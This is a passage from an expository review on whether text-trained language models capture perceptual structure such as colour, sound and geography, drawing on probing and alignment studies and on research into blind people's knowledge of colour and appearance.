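Single common words are the easiest case. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, ran similar tests on 953,522 names that website visitors had invented for particular colours, such as "mustard taxi yellow" and "funeral roses". They scored each name for how subjective and how concrete its wording was. The models matched colour space poorly overall, and did worse on more subjective names. fastText, an older method that gives each word a single vector, again performed comparably to the other models.

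Loyola and colleagues suggest that models may need grounding to handle names like these. A simpler explanation is that the names contain little information about the colour. A sighted reader couldn't say with confidence which colour a stranger had called "funeral roses", and the study did not measure how well people would do at matching names to colours.

The same models were good at comparing colours. They saw examples such as "Rotten meat red is darker than ripe red pepper", then had to supply the comparative for a new pair of names. The dataset contained 81 comparatives. The models often ranked the correct word first, and did almost as well when the names were subjective. Some of this success may come from favouring common words like "darker". Still, a model could encode that one thing is darker than another without storing colours in a form that a linear probe can turn into coordinates.

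*Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations* (2024) compared models' colour-word associations with those of Japanese participants, who linked red with "spicy", for example. It found that the latest models were closer to people than earlier ones, but still did relatively poorly on emotions and on impressions such as "old fashioned".

### Do newer models have a better map of colour?

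In 2026 the same team tested more recent open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on colour descriptions in several languages (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*). At every layer, they compared the similarities between colours in the model with those in CIELAB, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On samples of 122 English descriptions, the best layers scored only 0.20 to 0.26, and the final layers scored 0.08 to 0.17.

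The best layer for Llama, Mistral and Qwen was the input layer, where each word fragment has a fixed vector that the model has not yet combined with those of neighbouring fragments. This fits the earlier success of word counts, because much of these models' information about colour is already attached to individual words. Peak scores were three to four times as high for descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", as for descriptions without one, such as "dull teal".

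A linear probe on one of the Mistral model's early layers could nevertheless tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy. The probe could have done this just by learning to put "red" and "orange" in one group and "blue" and "green" in the other, so the result doesn't show that the model represents orange as lying between red and yellow.

At least in the early layers, the similarities among colours matched much more closely between languages than they matched CIELAB. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models have learned how people talk about colour rather than how it looks. They also take the weak match in the final layers as support. But the final layers have to choose the next word, and a map of colour may no longer be useful at that stage.

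Models that learn from pictures show a similar decline. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, gave colour samples to eleven image models and compared the results with overlapping colour categories from a large human survey. In nine of the models, the match weakened in the layers closer to the output. So a decline in the late layers doesn't show that a model lacks vision.

Igali and Shamoi also show that results depend heavily on the choice of human data. Their best match came from models that learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures. They cite another comparison, based on people's similarity judgments, in which the closest match was CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. A low score against CIELAB is a reason for caution about text-only models, but CIELAB is only one measure of how people organise colour.

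### Six kinds of perception

Marjieh and colleagues, whose method for comparing flavours appeared earlier, asked the models for judgments and did not examine their activations. Their 2023 study covered GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all of which have long since given way to newer systems. As with the flavours, each prompt included three human ratings as examples. The best correlations with human data were:

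| Sense | What the model received | Items | Correlation | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | frequencies in hertz | 25 | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | levels in decibels | 8 | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | hex codes | 14 | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | phonetic symbols | 16 | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | names of flavours | 10 | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | names of instruments | 12 | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

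Timbre is the quality that makes a clarinet and a trumpet sound different on the same note. A hex code gives the amounts of red, green and blue light in a screen colour, so #FF0000 is pure red.

Some of the lower scores may reflect disagreement among the human raters rather than gaps in what the models knew. For consonants, Marjieh and colleagues split their raters into two groups and found that the groups' ratings correlated at only 0.46. GPT-4 could hardly have done much better than its 0.57 against data that noisy. For pitch, the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.90, about the same as GPT-4's score. There were no such figures for taste or timbre, so it is hard to know how far the models fell short of human performance there.

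### Were the answers already in the prompt?

For all three senses on which the model scored highly, it received numbers that already contain much of the structure. For loudness, a model can get the order right by subtracting one decibel level from the other, without any information about what a loud sound is like.

The three human ratings gave further help. One loudness example rated two equal tones 1.0, another rated tones 1 decibel apart 0.51, and the third rated tones 1.5 decibels apart 0.35. The pitch examples also follow a clear trend once the frequencies are converted to semitones, the steps between neighbouring keys on a piano:

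| Distance between the notes | Human rating in the prompt |
|---|---|
| 4 semitones | 0.74 |
| 9 semitones | 0.46 |
| 15 semitones | 0.20 |

A model that simply continued this trend would already do quite well.

It would miss the octave, though. Notes an octave apart are 12 semitones apart, and the higher has twice the frequency of the lower. Western listeners find such notes more alike than their distance would suggest. The models' ratings also rose sharply at exactly 12 semitones, although none of the three examples was an octave. The models must have learned this in training, perhaps from writing about music. When asked to explain its ratings, GPT-4 mentioned octaves and harmonic relations.

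There is similar evidence for colour. Marjieh and colleagues gave the models 330 colours as hex codes and asked them to name each one from a list of 15, once in English and once in Russian. Russian has separate basic words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*), and GPT-4 used both for different regions of colour space, as Russian speakers do. The hex codes were the same in both languages, so arithmetic on the codes can't explain the difference between them. GPT-4's naming still differed noticeably from people's, with "turquoise" as the main name for 46 colours, compared with 15 for English speakers.

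The models may also have been trained on some of the answers, because the human data for colour, loudness, taste and timbre came from published studies. But the data for pitch and consonants were new, and GPT-4 did about as well on those as the human raters' agreement allowed, so memorised data can't explain the whole result.

### Sounds described in words

*AuditoryBench++* (Yoo et al., 2025) tested models on sounds named or described in words, without numbers. For instance, models had to say which of two instrument sounds was higher in pitch. Each comparison had two options, so a model could get about half of them right by guessing.

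| Task | Always choosing the commonest answer | Four text models |
|---|---|---|
| Which sound is higher? | 52% | 42–57% |
| Which sound is louder? | 57% | 46–59% |
| Which sound lasts longer? | 56% | 54–56% |
| Which animal makes this sound? | 27% | 56–72% |
| Questions about a sound scene described in writing | 25% | 68–72% |

The models did well at matching animals to written sounds such as "meow" and at answering questions about written descriptions of sound scenes, but both tasks involve words as much as hearing. On the three comparisons, the models scored close to chance. The sharp contrast with the correlations of 0.92 and 0.89 suggests that those correlations depended heavily on the numbers in the prompts.

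The contrast has limits. The four text models had about 4 to 30 billion parameters and were far from the strongest available even in 2025. The correct answers to the loudness questions came from the peak levels of recordings, which presumably also depend on how close the microphone was. Ok and colleagues describe such questions as trivial for humans but report no human scores. Even so, a model with a usable idea of how instruments sound should have beaten guessing on pitch by a wider margin.

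*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) lists studies that extend the method of asking for similarities to smell, numbers and other domains. *Odor Maps from the LLM-derived similarity scores* (2026) used 12,720 ratings from GPT-4o-mini to map odour words. *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings* (2025) tested models on which of two items has more of a given quality, including qualities of taste and odour. GPT-4.1 consistently did better than GPT-4o, but on average it did slightly worse than a much smaller Llama model whose internal vectors the researchers read directly. This suggests that a model can contain more information than its answers show.

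### Could every colour be in the wrong place?

A model might reproduce human judgements of colour similarity perfectly and still attach the names to the wrong colours. Suppose there were only four hues, evenly spaced round a circle in the order red, yellow, green, blue, with a similarity of 0.5 between neighbours and 0.1 between opposites. If every name moved one place round, so that "red" went where yellow was, "yellow" where green was, and so on, every pair of names would keep the same similarity.

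There are 24 ways to assign four names to four places, and eight of them leave the similarities unchanged. Four come from turning the circle by zero, one, two or three places, and the other four come from flipping it over and then turning it in the same ways. Someone with only the table of similarities could not tell which of the eight was right. This is a version of the old philosophical question of whether one person's experience of red could be another person's experience of blue without either finding out.

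The puzzle depends on the hues being evenly spaced. If red and yellow are slightly more alike, with a similarity of 0.6, only two of the eight assignments still fit: the original and the one that swaps red with yellow and green with blue. If yellow and green are also slightly less alike, at 0.4, only the original fits.

Real colour space is lopsided in many such ways. The most vivid yellows are light, while the most vivid blues are fairly dark. People also use "green" for a much larger region than "yellow". With enough colours and accurate measurements, these irregularities might leave only one good way to match one person's colours to another's.

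*Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) compared people's similarity judgments of 93 colours. A computer could match the judgments of people with typical colour vision to one another without being told which colour was which, but it could not match them to colour-blind people's judgments this way.

### Matching people's colours to a model's

An earlier paper, *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023), used the same method on language models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the dissimilarity of every pair of the 93 colours from their hex codes. Unlike in Marjieh and colleagues' study, the models saw no examples of human ratings. The human ratings came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness.

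An ordinary correlation takes for granted that people's red corresponds to the model's red. The matching method removes the labels and looks for the correspondence that makes this sum as small as possible:

cost = Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

Here D_ij is people's rating of how different colours i and j are, and D′_kl is the model's rating for colours k and l. Γ_ik is how strongly the method matches people's colour i with the model's colour k. Suppose people put red and orange 0.2 apart, and the model puts red and blue 0.9 apart. Matching red to red and orange to blue would then add (0.2 − 0.9)² = 0.49 to the cost. Matching orange to orange instead would add almost nothing if the model also put red and orange about 0.2 apart.

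The researchers brought back the labels only at the end, to count how many of the 93 colours had found their counterparts. Chance would give about one colour, or 1.1%. They compared the typical human ratings with those of the models, with distances from two standard colour formulas, and with the ratings of colour-blind people:

| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours matched without labels |
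|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| CIELAB distance | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| Distance between red, green and blue values | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4's correlations are only slightly better than those of the CIELAB formula, but GPT-4 matched 85 colours while the formula matched four. Kawakita and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments do not simply reflect either formula and that they include something learned from training data.

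That conclusion is probably right, but the comparison may be a little unfair to the formulas. The matching method uses the sizes of the dissimilarities, whereas a rank correlation uses only their order. People can't give a rating above 7, so their ratings of very different colours bunch together at the top, while CIELAB distances keep increasing. The researchers rescaled every table to run from 0 to 1, but this doesn't remove the bunching. Putting the distances through a curve like the one Abdou and colleagues used would give a stronger baseline. Without that baseline, the result doesn't quite rule out that GPT-4 works from a formula and adjusts for how people use rating scales.

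GPT-4 is also not a text-only learner, because its training included images. A later section discusses whether the images explain its advantage. GPT-3.5 is closer to the text-only case and matched only 11 colours, although its mismatches tended to be between similar colours. The strongest evidence that a model shares the detailed human structure of colour therefore comes from a model trained partly on images.

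*Response to Open Review of Kawakita et al., 2023* explains that a shared structure is necessary for two people to have the same experience of colour, but that even a perfect match is not enough to establish it. A language model is unlikely in practice to swap red and blue, because text ties the words to blood, tomatoes and the sky as well as to each other. Those ties let a model correctly say what colour a tomato is, but they don't show that it has any experience of red.

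## Do text-trained models represent space and the look of scenes?

Geography is a stricter test than colour, because every place has exact coordinates and there are far more place names than common colour words. Text contains many clues to where places are, such as mentions of borders, flight times and weather. Gatti and colleagues (2022) note in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations* that even simple models built on which words occur together recover some properties of geographical maps.

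### A map inside Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether Llama-2, a family of text-trained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, represents where places are. They compiled three lists of place names, with 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The lists included lakes and buildings as well as towns, and the New York list had schools, churches and public housing.

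They ran each name through the model, recorded the activations at its last word fragment, and fitted a linear probe for latitude and longitude. The probe's coefficients W minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here A contains the activations, with one row per place, and Y contains the true coordinates. The second term penalises large coefficients, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training data. These are the shares of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explained on places it had not been fitted to:

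| Places | Smallest Llama-2 | Largest Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |

A score of 0.91 still leaves a typical error of √(1 − 0.91), or 0.3, standard deviations of the coordinates. If the latitudes had a standard deviation of 25 degrees, the probe would typically miss by about 7.5 degrees, or 830 km. That is accurate enough to place Lyon in western Europe but not to identify its country as France.

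Spelling may account for some of the accuracy, since a name that starts with "San" or ends in "-grad" suggests a region. But it can't account for all of it, because every model received the same names and Llama-2 did much better than the Pythia models, which had trained on about a seventh as much text.

### Does the model use the map?

A probe can produce a map that the model doesn't contain. If a model stores only which country each place is in, the probe could learn to output "46 degrees north" whenever it detects France and "36 degrees north" whenever it detects Japan. It would put every French town in the middle of France, but the result would still look like a decent map of the world.

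To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark removed all the places in one country from the probe's training data, used the probe to locate them, and repeated this for other countries. For each place, they measured the error as the percentage of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Guessing would give 50%. For the largest model, the error was 7% normally and 16% with the country removed. When they removed a borough of New York, the error rose from 26% to 43%, not much better than guessing.

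The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, but they concede that a hierarchy of regions could produce the same result.

The model may not use the map even if it is there, so Gurnee and Tegmark searched for individual neurons closely related to the probe and switched some of them off. Without one such neuron, the probability that the smallest Llama-2 gave to "Europe" at the end of a phrase about Mount Etna being one of the tallest active volcanoes there fell to about a seventh of what it had been (a rise in loss of 1.97). Another neuron mattered most in descriptions of climate, such as a town's average temperature in January.

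These examples come from the ten contexts where each neuron mattered most, so they don't show how much the model relies on the neurons in general. A model could also place Etna in Europe without representing its coordinates. The evidence is better for dates. When Gurnee and Tegmark set a neuron that tracks time to different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book was written. A similar test for space would shift a town's location north inside the model and check whether the model then recommended warmer clothes.

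### Teaching "left" with a few examples

Words like "left" and "north" can apply anywhere, unlike a place name, which always refers to the same spot. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on such words using small text grids. Each grid was filled with zeros except for a single 1, and the model had to name the 1's position. The prompt gave a few grids with the correct words and then a new grid. In the harder version, the examples left out some of the words, so they might show north and east when the test was on south and west.

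The web contains plenty of grids and tables, so a model might succeed from memory. Patel and Pavlick controlled for this by rotating the directions that the words refer to. In a rotated world, "north" might mean the right-hand side of the grid and "east" the bottom, but north is still opposite south, and the other relations between the words also hold. In a random world, they shuffled the words, which destroyed these relations. A model that has learned how the words relate should do as well in a rotated world as in the original, and badly in a random one.

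Like the four evenly spaced hues in the previous section, the four main compass directions can be arranged in eight ways that keep the relations between them the same. An example of north cuts the eight to two, since east and west could still be swapped. An example of east then leaves one, so a learner that already has the relations can work out the other directions from those two examples.

GPT-3 named words missing from its examples with this accuracy:

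| Words | Original | Rotated | Random | Guessing among words of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Eight compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours, shown as amounts of red, green and blue | 23% | 21% | 11% | about 0% |

Rotation made almost no difference, so GPT-3 was using relations between the words and not just remembering labelled grids. But it did so unreliably, since any adult who understood the task would get far more than 30% of the compass directions right. Some of the errors may come from the test itself, because a single 1 in a grid can hardly distinguish "up" from "top". With three attempts per question, GPT-3's scores in the original worlds rose to 64%, 60% and 34%. The GPT-2 models mostly did no better on directions than guessing.

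The scores of GPT-3 (2020) and Llama-2 (2023) are evidence that text can teach some spatial structure, but current models may do better.

### Do language models and image models converge?

A model could represent where the Eiffel Tower is without representing what it looks like. One way to test whether a language model represents how things look is to compare it with a model trained on images. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from.

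Their main test used 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions. For each caption, they found the ten other captions closest to it in the language model. For the matching picture, they found the ten closest pictures in the image model. The score is the average overlap between the two lists:

score = (1/n) Σ |N_text(i) ∩ N_image(i)| / k

where n is the number of pairs, k is 10, and N(i) is the list of neighbours for item i. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it tended to agree with the image models, but the scores reached only 0.16. So even the best pairs of models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong or weak agreement.

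They also give a theoretical reason to expect convergence. Some models learn by judging which observations occur together. In an ideal case, the similarity such a model assigns to a and b is, up to a constant,

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. Suppose sand appears in 10% of scenes, the sea in 10%, and both together in 5%. By chance, they would appear together in 1%, so the PMI is the natural logarithm of 5, or about 1.6. If photographs and descriptions recorded the same scenes in full, both would give a PMI of 1.6, and a model trained on either would put sand and sea equally close together.

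The proof requires every photograph and every description to preserve all the information about an event, but real ones don't. Writers often leave out details such as the sand on a beach because readers will assume they are there. Huh and colleagues doubt that language can fully describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and point out that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. They suggest that the information two kinds of data share limits how closely the representations of models trained on them can match.

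### How much of the agreement holds up?

Later work has narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some similarity scores go up with the size of the models even if the models have nothing in common. Wider networks produce more numbers per item, and deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers in which to find a lucky match. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of captions and pictures many times and computed

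corrected score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

where s is the original score and τ is a level that shuffled pairs exceed only about 5% of the time.

After this correction, the correlation between a common measure of overall similarity and the quality of the language model fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that text and image models increasingly agree on which things are close to each other, but not on how close they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours to the links that join a whole collection together. This agreement also weakened substantially when the distances had to match.

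Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious problem in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They kept the 1,024 original pairs as queries but searched for each model's neighbours in much larger collections. Agreement between a language model and an image model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million.

A photograph of a car shows why this happens. In a small collection there may be only one other car, so both models choose it. In a collection of millions, the image model finds a car in the same pose and the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Collection size can't be the whole explanation, because two image models, or two language models, compared with each other still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

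Missing detail in the captions only partly explains the gap. Longer captions improved the agreement between text and images, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Better language models may not close the gap either. Recent models with higher scores on reasoning tests matched image models less closely than expected from the earlier trend, although the trend partly continued on tests closer to next-word prediction.

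Agreement on broad categories did survive. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. That would probably be enough to tell a beach from a car park, but perhaps not to tell which of two beaches looks more inviting. Agreement with an image model is also an indirect measure of how scenes look to people, since image models organise images differently from people.

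### Asking a model to imagine seeing

Most of these comparisons use the activations a model produces as it reads a caption once. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, let the model write something first. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, which they describe as trained only on text. A SEE prompt asked the model to imagine seeing what the caption described, a HEAR prompt asked it to imagine hearing it, and a neutral prompt mentioned neither sense.

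The model then generated 128 tokens (words or word fragments). Wang and colleagues averaged its activations over the new text and all layers. They compared the result with DINOv2, a model trained only on images, and BEATs, a model trained only on sounds, using the same measure of nearest-neighbour overlap as Huh and colleagues.

Writing a continuation improved the agreement even with the neutral prompt. The SEE prompt brought the largest model closer to the image model and further from the sound model, and the HEAR prompt did the reverse. The prompts did not help when the model only read the caption, so the improvement depended on what the model wrote.

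One caption described *nasi goreng Pattaya*, fried rice in an omelette. With the neutral prompt, the model wrote about where people eat the dish, and the caption's neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the SEE prompt, it wrote about the omelette, the sauce and toppings such as shrimp, and the neighbours were other foods.

Wang and colleagues also varied the length of the text and the size of the model:

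- Length: agreement increased up to 256 tokens and could decline at 512, as the text wandered off the subject. At 32 or 64 tokens the model often did little more than restate the request.
- Size: larger models agreed more closely with the image and sound models under the matching prompt. Their SEE and HEAR activations were also easier to tell apart. Smaller models tended to treat a caption visually even when it described a sound.

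When the continuations were rewritten to remove sensory words but keep the events, agreement with both the image model and the sound model dropped significantly. Adding ten random visual words to each caption also made agreement worse, so the sensory details had to suit the scene.

This is good evidence that a model can learn from text what many things look like, and that it may not use that information until prompted. It is weaker evidence that the model does anything like picturing a scene. Asking it to "describe" could work better than asking it to "imagine", which suggests that the benefit comes from spelling out visual facts. The SEE prompt could also mislead the model. Given the caption "MOLA map of Suess", which referred to a map of part of Mars, the model began to speculate about Dr. Seuss.

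Wang and colleagues also tested whether the prompt helps with a practical task. Another model wrote captions for a set of images, and a Qwen3 model answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions about the images from the captions alone. Asking it to imagine seeing each scene raised its accuracy from 64.78% to 67.14%. Accuracy on questions involving calculation or translation did not improve. The gain is statistically significant but small, and the Qwen3 model still depended on captions from a model with access to the images.

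### Knowing where things are and moving among them

Llama-2's map was least accurate for New York, the only list of places that covered distances people usually walk. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected this because most of the New York places are obscure. They think sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities.

But knowing the layout of a city is different from having a sense of balance. A man with an inner-ear infection may know exactly where his bathroom is and still fall over on the way there, because his inner ear is sending the wrong signals about which way he is tilting. A text-only learner can read about dizziness and advise him to hold on to the wall. This takes factual knowledge about balance, and neither coordinates nor a list of similar pictures would show whether the learner has it. Comparing models' ratings of bodily movement with people's,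 as a later section does, is a more direct test.

The comparison with image models would also be hard to repeat for movement. Huh and colleagues observe that robotics has no standard way of representing the state of the world comparable to those for images and text. They attribute this partly to expensive, slow hardware, which limits the amount and variety of data robots can collect.

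## What do people learn from language about a sense they lack?

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), the philosopher John Locke describes a blind man who had tried hard, with the help of books and friends, to understand the names of colours. The man boasted that he knew what "scarlet" meant, and when a friend asked, he said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke took this to show that no amount of explanation can give people an idea that has to come through a sense they lack. He also thought that a blind man who had learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to be the name of their texture.

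Modern evidence suggests that blind people understand more about colour than was once thought. In the 1980s, the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied Kelli, a blind four-year-old. She knew that colours belong to physical objects and that people can perceive them only with their eyes. She also knew that milk is white, grass is green and her dog was golden.

Even the answer about the trumpet is partly reasonable, because scarlet and a trumpet blast are both intense and attract attention. The man named the wrong sense, but he had a fair idea of how scarlet affects people.

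### Staring, peeking and glimmering

*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) describes an experiment in which Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to rate how similar verbs of sight are in meaning. The two groups gave extremely similar ratings. Both treated staring as intense and prolonged and peeking as brief, and both distinguished a flash, which is intense and intermittent, from a glow, which is low and steady.

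Ostarek and Bottini point out that blind people may not have learned all this from language. Staring takes muscular effort and attention, which a blind person can feel. A twinkle differs from a blaze in intensity, and a glow from a flicker in steadiness, and sounds also differ in both ways. A text-only learner has no experience of effort or sound, so the result is weaker evidence about such a learner than it first appears.

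### Does a hippo have fur?

*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 adults who had been blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults, of 20 and 35 people. In the main task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles, first by one aspect of appearance and then by another. For every pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put the two in the same pile, and then correlated these shares between groups.

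They also measured how easily sighted people could put each aspect into words, using Simpson's diversity index, which is roughly the chance that two descriptions picked at random use the same word. If six people describe a pile as "white" and four as "pale", the index is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or 0.47.

| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
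| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, even though it is the easiest part of appearance to describe, which suggests that they don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. Sighted people made piles of white, pink, black and grey animals, but blind people didn't group the animals this way.

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people infer much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that robins are birds can infer that they have wings and feathers. This works less well for colour, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

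The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants thought hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, and 30% thought the same of elephants. When the researchers asked whether a parrot, an ostrich or a giraffe differed most in shape from the other two, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, presumably because the ostrich and giraffe both have long necks and legs. Among blind participants, 63% chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inferring an animal's features from its kind could also be more accurate than relying on sight. Most blind participants correctly said sharks have scales, while most sighted participants said they have skin, because a shark's scales are too fine to see easily.

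Blind people were more accurate about broad groups of animals than about individual animals. Blind and sighted people both knew that elephants are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people consistently judged bears to be larger than cows.

Locke would have explained the difference between shape and colour another way. He thought a blind man could learn a statue's shape from a description, because he knows shapes by touch, but not its colour. Kim and colleagues say their results can't fully rule this out. This matters for a text-only learner, which has never touched anything and so might lack what blind people use to understand words for shape.

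### Do blind people learn from word statistics or by inference?

The study drew two published replies. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, argued that people don't necessarily describe colours just because they are easy to describe. They searched 750 million words of subtitles for the same 30 animals. For 23 of them, the colour people mentioned most often was not the typical one. "White elephant" was more common than "grey elephant". When speakers gave an animal a colour, it was the typical one only 25% of the time. Blind people could therefore have been learning from descriptions, but poor ones.

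The same bias probably affects writing about the body, since people don't need to write that a hug is warm or that a chair holds a person up. A learner that relied on simple counts would overestimate how common white elephants are compared with grey ones.

Ostarek and colleagues also found a circularity in the theory of inference from kind. Before blind people can infer that a crow has feathers, they have to learn that a crow is a bird, and they probably learn that through language too. Ostarek and colleagues think that learning from descriptions and learning by inference can't be separated.

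In the second reply, *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019) proposed that people could learn about appearance from which words occur together. For example, they could learn a banana's colour from the frequent pairing of "banana" and "yellow". On this view, a blind person could learn that ostriches have feathers without having to reason that ostriches are birds and birds have feathers. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) answered that models, too, would learn more about appearance from text if they made inferences, such as that bears have fur because lions do.

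The sorting task can't settle this. "Parrot" and "ostrich" both occur near "feathers" and "beak", so word statistics would also make the giraffe the odd one out. The two explanations are also more similar than they seem. The toy language model in the first section separated plants from animals just by learning to predict words, and such a model can extend what it learns about one mammal to another. Whether that counts as inference depends partly on the definition. A better test would use objects that no one has written about.

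### Explaining the colours of unfamiliar things

In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to name a common colour of various things, such as bananas, fire engines and trousers. They also asked how likely two randomly chosen examples of each thing were to be the same colour.

Blind participants often disagreed with sighted participants about the colors of objects. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, report that all sighted participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while only half of the blind participants did. The groups did not differ when judging whether two objects of the same kind would match in color. Both thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to match than two cars.

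Blind and sighted people also made similar predictions about objects that were new to them. *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, a Johns Hopkins University press release by Rosen, describes these as gems and gadgets from a remote island. No one could have memorised their colours, so a blind person who expects two gems of one kind to match must be applying something more general, such as the belief that a gem's colour comes from what it is made of. This is better evidence for inference than the sorting task, but it isn't conclusive, because the way people use the word "gem" could itself suggest that gems of one kind share a colour.

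The participants' explanations are harder to attribute to word statistics. Trott reports in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that blind and sighted participants both explained the colours of natural things by growth or evolution, and the colours of manufactured things by what people want and need. Almost all sighted participants said that polar bears are white to blend in with the snow, while some blind participants said that they are black to absorb heat. Polar bears do have black skin under their fur, but the answer is interesting mainly because it gives a sensible purpose for the wrong colour.

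In an earlier experiment cited in the 2019 animal study, blind and sighted people judged how similar common objects were. Blind people were less likely to take colour into account, even if they could correctly say that bananas are yellow, so asking about the colours of fruit would not have revealed this difference.

### Is red heavier than yellow?

Colours make impressions on people that are separate from the facts about them. Most people say, for example, that red is heavier than yellow, although neither has a weight. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) put the question to 46 sighted people and 46 people who had become totally blind before the age of three and had no visual memory of colours. Their test statistics imply that 42 of the sighted participants and 31 of the blind ones chose red.

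Blind people must have picked up this association without seeing red or yellow, most likely from language. But only 67% of them (31 of 46) made it, compared with 91% of sighted people, so seeing colours seems to strengthen the association. There was no such gap for a boulder, which both groups could have felt. Most people in each group called it sour rather than sweet.

Blind people may also share many of sighted people's emotional associations with colour. Banks, Borghi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus Paper*, report that 12 people blind from birth rated colours much as sighted people did on many emotional scales, although individuals varied a lot. Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues (2021), in *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, studied colour blindness instead, asking 64 colour-blind men and 66 men without colour blindness to match 12 colours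 with 20 emotions. The two groups' answers correlated at 0.82 for colour names and 0.80 for colour patches.

These results give some support to the idea that language can convey valence, but colour-blind men see many colours, so their answers don't depend wholly on what other people have told them. The link between black and sadness is also a convention with a long history in writing and dress. The relief of lying down after a long walk is not, so it might be harder to learn from what people say.

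### Do touch and movement fill the gap?

Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, asked 17 blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers to rate 100 nouns for how strongly people experience each thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body. Most of the blind participants had lost their sight at birth, and the rest by the age of five. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average ratings for two of the senses were:

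| Sense | Blind participants | Sighted participants |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | 4.09 | 4.36 |
| Touch | 3.35 | 2.74 |

The difference for sight was not statistically significant, though with groups of 17 a small difference could easily go undetected. The difference for touch was significant, and it appeared for food, fabrics, musical instruments and things with a strong smell, but not for animals.

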